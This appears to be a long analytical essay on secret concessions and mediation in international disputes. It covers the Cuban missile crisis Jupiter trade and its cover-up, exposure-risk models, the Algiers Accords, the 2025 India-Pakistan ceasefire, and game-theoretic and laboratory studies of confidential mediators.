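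A promise that its maker can deny is hard to trust. Robert Kennedy was a good messenger because Dobrynin could assume that the president's brother spoke for the president. He refused to put anything in writing, but he gave his word and pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some American troops from Thailand. He also named Rusk and Llewellyn Thompson, an adviser on Soviet affairs, as people who could confirm the understanding. The time limit gave Moscow a way to check whether the promise was kept.

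None of this was as good as a signed letter, which Khrushchev could have published if Kennedy broke his word, but that also made a letter dangerous to the Kennedys. More proof of a secret concession makes the recipient safer but leaves the party making it more exposed.

The parties should also agree in advance what happens if one of them reveals the deal. Suppose A has secretly agreed to take 43 of the prize. If B publishes the deal before A has carried it out, A loses 15 in standing and is left with 28, less than the 40 it would get by fighting. A would then rather cancel, at least if it loses little by breaking its word. B gets 57 − 15 = 42 from the deal and only 40 from a fight, so it has good reason to keep quiet.

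That restraint disappears once A has delivered the concession. After April 1963, Washington could no longer threaten to keep the Jupiters in Turkey if Moscow revealed the deal. It had to rely on the Soviets wanting more private dealings, and Dobrynin had recommended telling Robert Kennedy that Moscow would respect the secrecy and wished to continue the confidential exchanges. A party should not make a secret concession if its opponent gains more from boasting about it than from future dealings. Even an opponent that keeps its word cannot prevent someone else from disclosing the concession later, which does harm of its own.

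A deal can't stay secret when outsiders will see the concession and can think of only one reason for it. Cryptography can hide offers but not the removal of missiles by truck. The State Department therefore refused to help journalists photograph the dismantling, but it also advised Italy and Turkey not to stop them from photographing the trucks, since that would have created too much mystery. A deadline that reassures the opponent can also reveal the deal to others. Several senior Italians guessed that Washington and Moscow had an agreement, partly because the Americans were in such a hurry to begin by 1 April.

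If no innocent explanation is available, the parties need terms they can defend in public. On 25 October, two days before Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin, the State Department proposed one such arrangement, in which the United Nations would take control of the Soviet missile bases in Cuba and the American ones in Turkey (National Security Archive, 2012).

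## What a secret concession costs later

Kennedy began protecting the secret on 28 October 1962, the day Khrushchev gave way. He telephoned three former presidents that day, and The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) quotes the calls from his secret recordings. He misled Dwight Eisenhower about the trade over Turkey and told Harry Truman "we rejected that". He told Herbert Hoover that the Soviets had gone back to "their more reasonable position", by which he meant accepting an American promise not to invade Cuba.

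Kennedy also had a hand in the first popular account of the crisis, which Charles Bartlett and Stewart Alsop, two journalists close to him, wrote for The Saturday Evening Post that December. They quoted Rusk as saying, "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." They also quoted an unnamed official who accused Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, of wanting "a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Stevenson had urged Kennedy to consider trading missiles. According to the historian Gregg Herken, cited in The Nation, the official was Kennedy himself, who pencilled the line into a draft. Kennedy then told an aide to assure Stevenson that the president had never discussed the crisis with any reporter.

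Officials did not tell their allies and some of their own commanders the full truth. The Joint Chiefs of Staff informed senior commanders that a withdrawal of the Jupiters was under "serious consideration", although Kennedy had already decided on it. On 30 March 1963, according to the National Security Archive, the State Department told its embassies in Ankara and Rome to avoid any "fallacious comparison" with the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba. The submarine visit to Izmir, which began the day before the dismantling in Turkey, gave the press another story. One headline read "Submarine which scares Soviets is in Izmir".

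The secret came out gradually. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, told parliament that his government had learned in 1963 of an American deal with Moscow. Graham Allison, a Harvard professor, inferred a deal in 1971 from Robert Kennedy's memoir. Proof came only in the late 1980s, when the Kennedy library began releasing transcripts of the tapes and Bundy admitted in a book that "we denied in every forum that there was any deal". The National Security Archive had to sue the State Department for its files. Some of the secrecy continued after it had stopped serving any purpose. The National Security Archive's *Defense Department Deletes Khrushchev's Public Statements about Jupiter Missiles in Turkey* (2014) describes officials censoring remarks that Khrushchev had made in public half a century earlier.

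### Whether Americans learned the wrong lesson

The most serious charge against the cover-up is that it led Americans to believe that firmness alone had won. Leslie Gelb, a former Pentagon and State Department official, made this argument in a 2012 essay, whose opening appears in RealClearHistory's *JFK Didn't Really 'Stare Down' Khrushchev* (2017). Gelb argues that the story in which Khrushchev made all the concessions set a standard of toughness that later presidents could not match, "because it never happened in the first place". A president who offered an enemy something in return looked weak by comparison. Gelb saw the effect in American reluctance to compromise with Iran over nuclear enrichment, or with the Taliban in Afghanistan.

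Vietnam is the most important case. Gelb, who directed policy planning at the Defense Department in the late 1960s, told WNYC Studios that the myth was part of the conversations there and that President Lyndon Johnson believed it. Johnson probably didn't know about the trade, since he was not among the officials told of it. McNamara, who was, told Charles Peters, founding editor of the Washington Monthly, that he had never informed Johnson. During the crisis, Johnson had argued for removing the Jupiters. Peters suggests that Johnson may have gone into Vietnam thinking he had been too conciliatory.

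However, Johnson's advisers Rusk, McNamara and Bundy all knew the secret, and all three were still in office when he escalated the war in 1965. Gelb's own example of rigidity is Rusk's instruction in late 1968 that officials could write a paper on negotiations but could not compromise on a non-Communist South Vietnam. Rusk had suggested the message about the Jupiters, so the false story can't have fooled him. He may have thought the public would accept nothing less, and the myth could have contributed to that, but he may equally have had reasons unconnected with Cuba.

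According to a summary by the United States Institute of Peace, the military historian Eliot Cohen offers a different explanation. He argues that the confrontation made the small circle of aides around Kennedy and Johnson overconfident, and that this helped lead to the Vietnam War. If he is right, publishing the promise would have done less good, because several of those aides already knew about it.

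It is also doubtful that the secret promise made the crisis look like a triumph of firmness. Sestanovich (2012), in *Of Myths and Missiles*, a reply to Gelb, points out that Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba was a public compromise from the start. He argues that the threat of American military action, not the offer on Turkey, made Khrushchev retreat. An American who knew every detail could still have concluded that threats work.

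The timing raises doubts too. Gelb concedes that Americans disliked compromising with enemies well before 1962. They also made deals afterwards, including a 1963 treaty with Moscow limiting nuclear tests. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013) found that the myth survived the disclosures and still dominated coverage of the fiftieth anniversary. Gelb's complaints about Iran and the Taliban date from 2012, more than twenty years after Sorensen's confession. In 2015 Washington agreed to let Iran enrich uranium to a low level, and in 2020 it made an agreement with the Taliban.

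The secret left the public, and probably Johnson, with a false account, and Gelb remembers people using that account in discussions of Vietnam. Whether it changed any particular decision is still conjecture. Peters says only that it "may have" influenced Johnson, and Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022) describes such false lessons as "arguably contributing" to a reliance on force.

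### People who could not judge the bargain

The loss of accountability is easier to establish, because it doesn't depend on what anyone would have done with the truth. Americans voted in congressional elections nine days after Khrushchev's announcement without knowing about the missile trade, so they could neither punish Kennedy for it nor give him credit. Stevenson was blamed for proposing a trade much like the one Kennedy had made.

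To keep the Turkish military cooperative, the administration let its negotiator discuss equipment worth up to $150 million for the coming year, instead of the planned $120 million. Congress could question the amount, but it had no way of knowing that part of it resulted from a secret promise to Moscow.

Turkey had the most at stake, since the missiles were on its soil. In early 1963 its foreign minister told the American ambassador of a "general uneasiness" that things affecting Turkey might be happening without its knowledge. The suspicion was correct, and the Turks could bargain over what would replace the Jupiters but not over whether Washington should offer Khrushchev their removal.

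Secrecy in October 1962 may have helped prevent a war, but that justifies keeping the concession secret only until the danger had passed. Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin that an announcement would tear NATO apart, and even Gelb considers the secrecy key to resolving the crisis, according to Ploughshares' *The Lost Art of Compromise*. By the end of April 1963, the Soviets had removed their missiles from Cuba and the Americans had taken down the last Jupiter in Turkey, so disclosure could no longer have stopped either withdrawal. If Washington had published the promise two years later, in April 1965, Americans would have learned of it during the period that Peters considers decisive for Vietnam.

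Disclosing the trade later would still have carried risks. Kennedy had expected to run again in 1964, and Turkey might have trusted Washington less whenever it found out. A president who plans to disclose a concession later also still has to lie in the meantime, since answering Truman's question with "no comment" would have revealed the secret, but the plan limits how long the lie lasts. When Sorensen cut the trade from *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, both Kennedy brothers were dead, and the secret no longer protected either man's career.

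### What the risk of exposure does to a deal

A party considering a secret concession has to allow for being found out. Suppose A would lose 15 in standing by yielding openly, and 30 if it yielded secretly and someone exposed it. The second figure is higher because observers would learn both that A gave way and that it deceived them. The doubling is an assumption, but there is some evidence for an added penalty. Joseph and Malis (2025), in *Cover Stories*, cite Rachel Myrick's finding that Americans disapprove more of an action when their leader takes it covertly.

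If the chance of exposure is *p*, A's expected loss from secrecy is 30*p*. The loss from yielding openly is 15, so A would do better to yield openly when *p* is above one half.

But a secret concession may not produce a settlement, even if it is better than yielding openly. In the dispute over a prize worth 100, A needs 40 plus whatever it expects to lose in standing, and B can give at most 45 if it has to yield publicly.

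| Chance of exposure | A's expected loss | Smallest share A accepts | Shares that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 to 45 |
| 10% | 3 | 43 | 43 to 45 |
| One in six | 5 | 45 | 45 only |
| 30% | 9 | 49 | None |
| 50% | 15 | 55 | None |

The deal therefore fails once the chance of exposure passes one in six, long before secrecy becomes worse than openness. That limit is hard to stay under. If nine people know the secret, and each independently has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 16.6%, just below the limit. A tenth person would raise it to about 18%, and the deal would fail.

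Leaders may also care much less about exposure in the distant future. Disclosure in 1963 could have ruined Kennedy, but by the 1980s it could no longer hurt him. Any lasting harm to public understanding or to an ally's trust falls mostly on other people, so a leader has reason to choose secrecy more often than voters would want.

### Hiding a concession behind a public one

Concealment can do harm even if nobody finds out. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022) models governments that hide their real policy behind a cooperative front. To avoid detection, a government has to monitor its own staff and restrict what they tell each other, which can make the policy much worse. The paper's example is German diplomacy in July 1914, but the Jupiters illustrate the problem on a smaller scale. General Lauris Norstad, the departing American commander in Europe, objected that removing them would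 weaken the country's nuclear forces. He apparently had no chance to weigh that against what Moscow had given in return.

Secrecy doesn't always prevent suspicion. Joseph and Malis model a leader who can pursue a goal by a public action, a secret one, or both. The audience dislikes the secret method and wants to punish the kind of leader who would use it. It sees the public action and the result, but may not see the secret action.

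When exposure is very likely, the leader avoids the secret method, and the audience attributes an unexplained success to luck. As exposure becomes less likely, the leader starts to take the risk, and the absence of evidence reassures the audience less. Suppose observers think it equally likely that a rival backed down because of a secret deal or for some innocent reason. If 80% of such deals come to light and none has in this case, observers should lower their estimate of the probability of a secret deal from 50% to about 17%. If only 10% come to light, they should lower it to about 47%.

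At low levels of exposure, the leader therefore needs a *cover story*. Joseph and Malis define this as a public action that the leader privately thinks is not worth taking for its own sake, but that gives the audience another explanation for the success. The action may attract suspicion at first and still help later, when people ask how the leader got the result.

Their data on American interventions from 1947 to 1989 show a pattern of this kind. In the quarter with the sparsest news media, the United States threatened or imposed sanctions in 8% of cases where it was intervening covertly and 2% of cases where it was not. In the quarter with the densest media, the figures were 3.5% with covert intervention and 8% without. These are simple comparisons, and governments may combine sanctions with covert action for many other reasons.

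Joseph and Malis think the promise not to invade Cuba was Kennedy's cover story, because he could point to it when Truman asked about Turkey. They add that his public threats made it easier to believe that the Soviets had simply been frightened. The promise did provide cover, but it doesn't fit their definition of a cover story well. Khrushchev had asked for it on 26 October, so Kennedy had good reason to offer it even if he had never intended to give up the Jupiters.

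### Talks that are only half secret

In the diplomacy over Russia's war in Ukraine, everyone knew talks were taking place, but outsiders couldn't see what the parties were offering. Mikhail Troitskiy calls this arrangement semi-secret in a talk reported in the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program's *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo‑Ukrainian War*. After the Alaska meeting of August 2025, American leaders announced progress and predicted a summit between Russia and Ukraine, which the Kremlin soon ruled out for the near term. Russia also reportedly suggested to an American envoy that it might exchange parts of the occupied south for unoccupied areas of the Donbas, but withdrew the idea after Kyiv and its European partners showed interest.

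Troitskiy argues that a party can advance and retreat like this because it faces few audience costs. The mediator gets the blame instead when the talks produce nothing, because it raised expectations by announcing them and can't say who is obstructing them without breaking confidence.

He recommends early public commitments that are hard to reverse, such as a guiding principle or a temporary ceasefire. But these also bring back the audience that secrecy was meant to keep away. A government that commits publicly to particular borders too early may be unable to give them up later. A ceasefire or a general principle is safer because it leaves the terms open.

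Troitskiy also suggests briefing legislators, allies and community leaders in confidence before the terms emerge. This would restore some accountability, though each person briefed could leak. In the example above, telling nine more people would raise the chance of exposure from 17% to about 30%, which is enough to prevent a settlement if A would still lose 30 from exposure. But people who already know about a concession are less likely to feel betrayed when it becomes public. If the briefings cut the loss from exposure to 15, A's expected loss would stay just below 5, and the two sides could still settle.

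## Letting a mediator propose the concession

A secret concession fails if someone exposes it, but the parties can publish a mediator's proposal in full, because their protection comes from the mediator having suggested the terms.

Suppose A publicly demands 60 of a prize worth 100, and B offers A 40. If A lowers its demand to 50, B may conclude that A gives way under pressure and hold out for A to accept 45. If a mediator instead suggests 50, and A agrees to take it if B does too, A has made no new offer. If B refuses, A can go back to demanding 60.

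Observers also have more ways to explain the acceptance. A party that accepts its opponent's demand was probably unwilling to fight, but one that accepts a mediator's proposal may think it fair or not want to offend the mediator. Tough parties can have these reasons too, so observers learn less about whether the party is tough. They still learn that A prefers 50 to a fight, whoever suggested the figure. And the mediator does little to protect A's reputation if everyone can see that the mediator is repeating B's demand.

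### Experiments with a suggested settlement

*The Impact of Alternative Modes of Third Party Intervention* (Bigoness, 1974) describes an experiment by Podell and Knapp (1969) that varied only the source of an offer. Students played union negotiators in wage talks. Their opponent, a research assistant posing as another student, bargained so rigidly that they reached deadlock. Each student then received the same concession on two different issues, once directly from the opponent and once through a mediator, and the students accepted it more readily from the mediator. Podell and Knapp concluded that a concession looks less like a sign of a weakening position when it comes through a mediator. But the mediator was the experimenter, evidently a professor, and Bigoness points out that the students may have thought management would not refuse him.

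Pruitt and Johnson (1970) studied how conceding feels in *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation*. They had 96 undergraduates bargain over a single issue against an opponent who followed a fixed schedule designed to produce an impasse. When a mediator suggested settling halfway between the two positions, the students made substantial concessions. The mediator's intervention also relieved the sense of personal weakness that otherwise comes with conceding, especially among students who were torn about conceding.

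The midpoint is also an obvious compromise, so some students may have moved because it seemed fair. They may also have been unusually receptive to a suggestion because the opponent had blocked every other way to agree.

### Waiting for the mediator

Johnson and Tullar gave some of their student bargainers a strong need to save face by setting up video and voice recorders and telling them the recordings were for a training film on "novice bargaining" to show to classes in the area. According to Bigoness, the recorded pairs who expected no outsider to step in came close to agreement. Those who expected a mediator or an arbitrator stayed moderately far apart, and those who expected an outsider to choose the better of their two proposals stayed furthest apart.

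Timing explains most of the apparent contradiction between these results and Pruitt and Johnson's. Pruitt and Johnson measured concessions after a mediator had spoken, while these pairs were still waiting for one. Bargainers who expect a mediator to split the difference have a reason to wait. If A demands 70 and B offers 30, the midpoint is 50. If A first comes down to 60, the midpoint falls to 45, so A loses 5 by conceding before the mediator does the splitting. A bargainer who worries about looking weak has a further reason to wait, because the same concession will be less embarrassing once the mediator has suggested it.

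Bigoness's own experiment fits this explanation. Pairs who expected no third party settled 11 contracts by themselves, while those who expected a mediator settled 2 out of 20 before the mediator stepped in. The pairs awaiting mediation also exchanged the fewest bids.

Timing can't explain everything, because Johnson and Tullar also found that pairs who received a suggested settlement were no more likely to agree afterwards than pairs who did not. One reason may be that they studied real pairs, in which both people had to accept. Pruitt and Johnson needed only one student to concede, because the opponent followed a script. The camera may also have mattered, since a mediator can make a bargainer feel less weak without persuading him that a classroom of strangers will see him as less weak.

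### How to arrange a mediated concession

The mediator should start by meeting each side alone, in what mediators call a *caucus*. Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy study the use of caucuses in neighbourhood disputes in *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*. The mediator asks each side for the worst terms it would accept and promises not to pass them on. The mediator should not say it will split the difference between the public positions, because each side would then have a reason to keep its position extreme.

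If the two sides' private limits overlap, the mediator drafts terms in its own name. It should avoid copying either side's last offer, even if that offer falls within the settlement range, because the other side would appear to have surrendered by accepting it.

Both sides then answer yes or no in confidence by the same deadline. The mediator announces the terms if both say yes, and otherwise reports only that there is no agreement. Suppose the proposal gives A 50, and A accepts but B refuses. B doesn't learn that A accepted. If B knew, it could treat 50 as A's new position and bargain down from there.

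Before anyone announces the deal, the parties and the mediator should agree on a public account of it. They need to settle who asked for the mediator, who will speak first, what each side may say about the other's concessions, and how much credit the mediator may take.

### The Algiers Accords

Algeria used several of these steps to end the Iran hostage crisis. Iranian students had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and 52 Americans were still captive a year later. President Jimmy Carter had frozen Iran's assets in the United States. Neither government wanted to appear to be giving in, and President-elect Ronald Reagan had publicly rejected paying a ransom.

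ADST's *The Iran Hostage Crisis Diplomatic Drama and Legal Innovation* (2022) reports that Washington and Tehran never negotiated directly. In December 1980 Iran demanded a deposit of $24 billion, supposedly to cover its frozen assets and the wealth stolen by the former Shah. Carter ignored the impossible demands and consulted the Algerians. The Stimson Center's *Lessons Learned Covering the Iran Hostage Crisis* reports that by early January negotiators from both countries were in Algiers, where Algerian officials worked with each delegation separately.

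Chikhaoui (2021), in *40 Years Later*, writes that when the talks stuck on the value of the assets, the mediators suggested replacing the usual treaty between two governments with a declaration by Algeria. On 19 January 1981 Algeria duly issued the terms in its own name, as the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981). It declared that the two governments had made "interdependent commitments", on the basis of "formal adherences" that it had received from each. (Chikhaoui calls the obligations "independent", which loses the point that each side's promise depended on the other's.)

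Each government could therefore say that it had given its word to Algeria, though this did not weaken the obligations. *Statement of Adherence on the United States-Iran Agreement* (Carter, 1981) described the undertakings that accompanied the declaration as an international agreement that would be legally binding once Iran had also adhered and both statements had been delivered.

The terms also gave each side something to tell its own public. Algeria arranged them under four points that Iran's parliament had set in November, so Iranian leaders could present the deal as American acceptance of parliament's conditions. On the fourth point, the Shah's wealth, Washington agreed only to freeze the property and make it easier for Iran to sue for it. Carter had promised to restore Iran's finances as far as possible to their state before the freeze, so he could say he was returning Iran's own money.

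Even the exchange went through Algeria. The United States put cash, gold and securities worth $7.955 billion into an escrow account in the name of Algeria's central bank. Iran then had to let the hostages leave, and the bank released the assets once the Algerian government certified that they had gone. Before that certification, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice.

| Use of the $7.955 billion | Amount |
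|---|---|
| Repaying loans from bank syndicates that included American banks | $3.667 billion |
| Held back for other bank debts and disputed sums | $1.418 billion |
| Transferred to Iran immediately | About $2.87 billion |

Iran would recover more of its frozen assets later, but the immediate transfer was a small fraction of what it had demanded in December.

Algeria's authorship was only one reason the deal worked. The escrow account dealt with distrust, which would have been an obstacle even without an audience. Iran also needed money because Iraq had invaded in September 1980, and Carter would leave office on 20 January. The case shows how two governments can settle without appearing to deal with each other, but they might also have settled without that arrangement.

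Algeria had also put its own reputation behind the deal. When an American spokesman said that the Reagan administration would have to study the agreements before committing to them, Algeria asked for an explanation as soon as possible, according to a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Algeria*. A mediator that issues the terms is embarrassed if either side abandons them, which gives both sides another reason to comply.

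### When the mediator takes the credit

The ceasefire between India and Pakistan in May 2025 had no agreed public account. India had struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 10 May, President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire on social media before India or Pakistan did, writing that the two countries had agreed to it after a night of talks mediated by the United States. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the two governments would also begin talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site.

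India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, gave a different account that evening. He said Pakistan's director general of military operations had telephoned his Indian counterpart that afternoon, and the two officers had agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. He did not mention American mediation. Indian officials denied agreeing to wider talks. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, thanked Trump for his role.

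The two governments needed opposite stories. Pakistan has long wanted outsiders involved in the dispute over Kashmir, while India has insisted since the Simla Agreement of 1972 that the two countries settle their differences directly. Indian voters therefore expect a tough government to refuse mediation, so accepting it is itself a concession. Misri's story gave India a better excuse, because in it Pakistan called first.

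Trump then made the excuse harder to sustain. On 12 May he said he had used trade to press both countries to stop, and offered to help resolve the Kashmir dispute. India denied that trade had come up. In June the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi accused Prime Minister Narendra Modi of surrendering after a call from Trump. Later that month Misri said Modi had told Trump by phone that India had not accepted mediation and never would.

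American officials had spoken to both sides during the fighting, so the Indian and American accounts may each be partly true, though it is unclear how much influence those calls had. The ceasefire survived Trump's claims, but they damaged Modi's standing at home and gave India a reason to be wary of even a quiet American role in the next crisis. Algeria had also publicly taken credit, by stating that both governments in its own mediation had asked it to act as an intermediary, but it did so in a text that both had accepted.

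### Do leaders look for cover, and does the peace last?

If leaders use mediators for political cover, they should be more likely to seek one when conceding would be unpopular. Beardsley (2010), in *Pain, pressure and political cover*, tested this on international crises since the First World War. Mediation was more likely when leaders faced higher potential audience costs for seeking peace, and when the parties were more inclined to make concessions. Beardsley suggests that a mediator can obscure who is responsible for a disappointing outcome or signal that compromise is prudent. States seemed to need this cover less when the conflict was very costly, presumably because the public could see why its leaders wanted to stop.

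These correlations show when mediation happens more clearly than why leaders accept it. They also don't show that mediation gives leaders political cover for concessions. The survey experiments in China and Japan suggest that it can, since United Nations mediation raised approval for backing down.

An agreement reached under a mediator's cover may be less durable. In *Agreement without peace?*, Beardsley (2008) examined crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation made it easier to settle but left agreements less durable in the long run. On his account, a mediator can create artificial incentives to agree, which fade as its influence wanes and the parties' demands change. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) summarise his results as a lower risk of renewed conflict for the first few years and a higher risk later.

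Ruhe and Volg (2021) reanalysed the evidence in *Sticks and carrots for peace* and disagreed. They focused on *manipulative* mediation, in which the mediator uses threats or rewards. It was associated with substantially greater stability than no mediation, but this advantage faded and was no longer significant after several years. They found no correlation between lighter mediation and stability.

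Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Imagine 100 crises that end with mediation and 100 that end without it:

| | Mediated | Unmediated |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict resumes in years 1–5 | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Conflict resumes in years 6–10 | 18 of 90 (20%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Still at peace after ten years | 72 | 63 |

In these invented figures, a mediated peace that has lasted five years is twice as likely as an unmediated one to collapse in the next five, yet more of the mediated cases are still at peace after ten years. The first comparison uses the *hazard*, the risk of relapse among cases that have lasted so far, and the second uses *survival*, the share of all cases that have lasted. The later hazard can be misleading because the weakest unmediated agreements may already have collapsed, leaving only the stronger ones in the comparison.

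In *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley (2021) accepted that survival shows policymakers' choices more clearly, and that lighter mediation did less for stability than he had originally found. But he argued that testing his theory requires looking at changes in the hazard, that Ruhe and Volg had misstated some of his claims, and that almost all of his original implications still held. Policymakers deciding whether to mediate should probably care more about survival, which makes the case against mediation look weaker than it did in 2008.

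It is also hard to know what would have happened without a mediator. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, warns that governments often accept mediation when they are already close to settling. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt visited Jerusalem in 1977, the year before Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel at Camp David, so Carter succeeded partly because peace was already possible. Laboratory experiments are less exposed to this problem, and those in *Mediating International Crises* also linked mediation to more agreements, as well as shorter crises and more satisfied parties.

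A mediator can propose a concession without adding threats or rewards. Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, contrasts two cases. Outsiders pressed Rwanda's government and rebels into the Arusha Accords of 1993 and promised a peacekeeping force, which arrived slowly and was weaker than expected. The accords failed, and genocide followed in 1994. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari had no leverage, but he helped draft an agreement with concessions on both sides, and the rebel movement became a legitimate political force. A tsunami and Indonesian military gains had already created momentum for peace. Beardsley thinks that without such momentum, a mediator with no leverage may struggle to get an agreement.

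## Why a mediator should withhold information

A mediator can prevent fights by promising confidentiality, even with no money, no power, and no information except what the parties choose to share, as Hörner, Morelli and Squintani show in *Mediation and Peace* (2015). The mediator has to make proposals that don't always reveal to one side how strong the other is.

In their model, two parties dispute a prize, and fighting destroys part of it. Each party is either strong or weak, meaning more or less likely to win a fight. Each knows its own strength but not its opponent's, and both know how common strong parties are. Each privately tells the mediator whether it is strong or weak, and may lie. The mediator then either recommends a division or gives up. The recommendation is not binding, and the two fight unless both accept it.

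### Keeping a strong party unsure

Suppose the prize is worth 1, fighting shrinks it to 0.6, and a strong party beats a weak one 90% of the time. Equally matched parties each win half the time.

| What a party expects from fighting | Against a weak opponent | Against a strong opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong party | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Weak party | 0.30 | 0.06 |

A weak party always prefers an even split to a fight. A strong party that puts the chance of a weak opponent at *w* expects 0.54*w* + 0.30(1 − *w*) from fighting. This is no more than the 0.5 it would get from an even split as long as *w* is at most five sixths. So if at least one party in six is strong, everyone will accept an even split without a mediator.

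Now suppose only 15% of parties are strong. A strong party then expects 0.504 from fighting and refuses the even split. If someone proposed an even split in every dispute, the parties would fight whenever at least one was strong, about 28% of the time. If a mediator instead passed on what it heard, a strong party that knew its opponent was weak would insist on at least 0.54.

The formulas of Hörner and colleagues give the best plan for this case:

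| What the parties report | Share of disputes | What the mediator does |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 72.25% | Proposes an even split 82% of the time, and otherwise 0.54 for one, chosen at random, and 0.46 for the other |
| One strong, one weak | 25.5% | Proposes an even split 75% of the time, and otherwise 0.54 for the strong party |
| Both strong | 2.25% | Proposes an even split 85% of the time, and otherwise gives up |

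A strong party offered 0.54 can work out that its opponent is weak, but it gains nothing by fighting, because it would expect to win only 0.54. If it is offered an even split, it can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Some strong parties with weak opponents are offered 0.54 instead, so among strong parties offered an even split, the chance of a weak opponent falls from 85% to 83.3%, which is just low enough for them to accept.

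The uneven proposals to two weak parties stop strong parties from pretending to be weak. Without them, a strong party that pretended to be weak could infer from an offer of 0.46 that its opponent was strong. It could accept that offer, fight whenever it received an even split, and expect 0.510 overall instead of 0.504.

### Why the mediator must sometimes give up

Weak parties have a more obvious reason to lie, since claiming to be strong brings a chance of 0.54. If the mediator never gave up, a weak party would expect 0.509 from claiming to be strong and 0.498 from telling the truth, so weak parties would all claim to be strong and the mediator would learn nothing.

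The risk of failed mediation deters weak parties from claiming to be strong. When both parties claim to be strong, the mediator sometimes leaves them to fight, and a weak party that lied can expect a payoff of only 0.06 from fighting a strong one. Leaving 15% of these pairs to fight is just enough to make lying no better than honesty. If everyone is then honest, the only fights are between two strong parties, in about 0.3% of all disputes. The mediator has to allow these fights even though both parties would have accepted an even split.

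Honesty is harder to obtain when the parties talk directly. A weak party that admits its weakness to a strong one always ends up with the smaller share, about 0.44 in this example, so it takes a stronger threat to deter it from claiming to be strong. In the best truthful version of direct talks that Hörner and colleagues analyse, two parties that both claim to be strong have to fight 94% of the time. Fights then occur in 2.1% of disputes, about six times as often as with the mediator. In their model, the mediator has this advantage only when fighting is very destructive, or when strong parties are neither too common nor too rare.

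The mediator also does as well as an arbitrator that can enforce its decisions. In the example, the best arbitrator would award a strong party 0.51 against a weak one. The strong party would rather fight once it realised its opponent was weak, but the award would be binding. A mediator can't get 0.51 accepted, but it gives the strong party 0.51 on average by sometimes proposing 0.54 and sometimes 0.50. Fights are equally rare under both, and Hörner and colleagues prove that this holds throughout their model.

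All of this depends on a mediator who will walk away. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, had already objected to earlier models of this kind, arguing that a mediator who wants peace would not deliberately cause a conflict after learning enough to prevent it. Hörner and colleagues accept that a mediator who can't commit to giving up may achieve no more than direct talks. A professional with a reputation to protect over many cases can perhaps make that commitment, but it is much less credible from a diplomat trying to stop one particular war.

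### A test with 144 players

In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tried the scheme on 144 people, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Anonymous pairs divided 100 points, which shrank to 70 if they fought. In a fight, a strong player took all 70 points against a weak one, and players of equal strength got 35 each. Each player's chance of being strong in any round was one in two in half the sessions and one in three in the other half.

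Every player took part in direct talks, in rounds with a computer mediator, and in rounds with another player as mediator. In the direct talks, players said they were strong or weak, or said nothing, and then made their demands. The computer followed the theory's best plan, which the experimenters explained and kept on screen throughout.

| Chance of being strong | Result | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
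|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | Weak players who admitted it | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| One in two | Pairs that settled | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| One in three | Weak players who admitted it | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| One in three | Pairs that settled | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Confidentiality made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicted, but it did not produce more peace. With the computer mediator, the theory predicted settlement rates of 87.5% and 78%.

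Part of the shortfall arose because some weak players still lied, which made the computer give up more often. The other main cause was that strong players turned down even splits. In the one-in-two sessions, where the computer's even split was supposed to leave them uncertain, strong players who had reported honestly refused more than a third of these offers.

Strong players had some reason to refuse an even split. If everyone is honest, a strong player offered 50 in these sessions expects exactly 50 from fighting, so the plan has no margin for error. If one weak player in ten lies, a strong player offered an even split is slightly more likely to face a weak opponent. Fighting is then worth about 50.3, and the best response is to refuse every time. Even with complete honesty, a strong player who expects other strong players to refuse does better by refusing too. When they were strong, 93%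 of players in these sessions earned within 5% of the best available result, but their small mistakes added up to many more fights.

A more cautious plan might work better. Casella and colleagues calculate that a mediator in the one-in-two sessions could stop concealing strength, give up more often on strong pairs, and still expect peace 80% of the time. Small lies would then no longer make it sensible to refuse the mediator's proposal. But the plan for the one-in-three sessions involved no concealment and still produced far less peace than predicted, so removing concealment is probably not enough. The players were also strangers with no audience to impress, so the experiment tests whether a mediator can help by keeping information private, but not whether one can help by giving leaders political cover.

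### Arming before the talks

A party that expects peace talks may arm beforehand to get better terms. Casella and colleagues report that Meirowitz and colleagues (2019) studied this danger using the same model and identified mediation that conceals strength as the only way of resolving disputes that would not lead to more arming and eventually more conflict.

The example with 15% strong parties shows why concealment could help. In direct talks, a strong party can expect 0.034 more than a weak one. With the best mediator it can expect only about 0.006 more, so a party has much less to gain by becoming strong. These figures are for a fixed share of strong parties, which arming would change. The laboratory result is also a reason for caution, because strong players refused so many even splits under the kind of mediation that Meirowitz and colleagues favour.

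### Whose warnings a party believes

Mediators often have information of their own and use it to warn one side that the other will fight. Kydd argues that such a warning works only if the mediator is biased towards the side that hears it.

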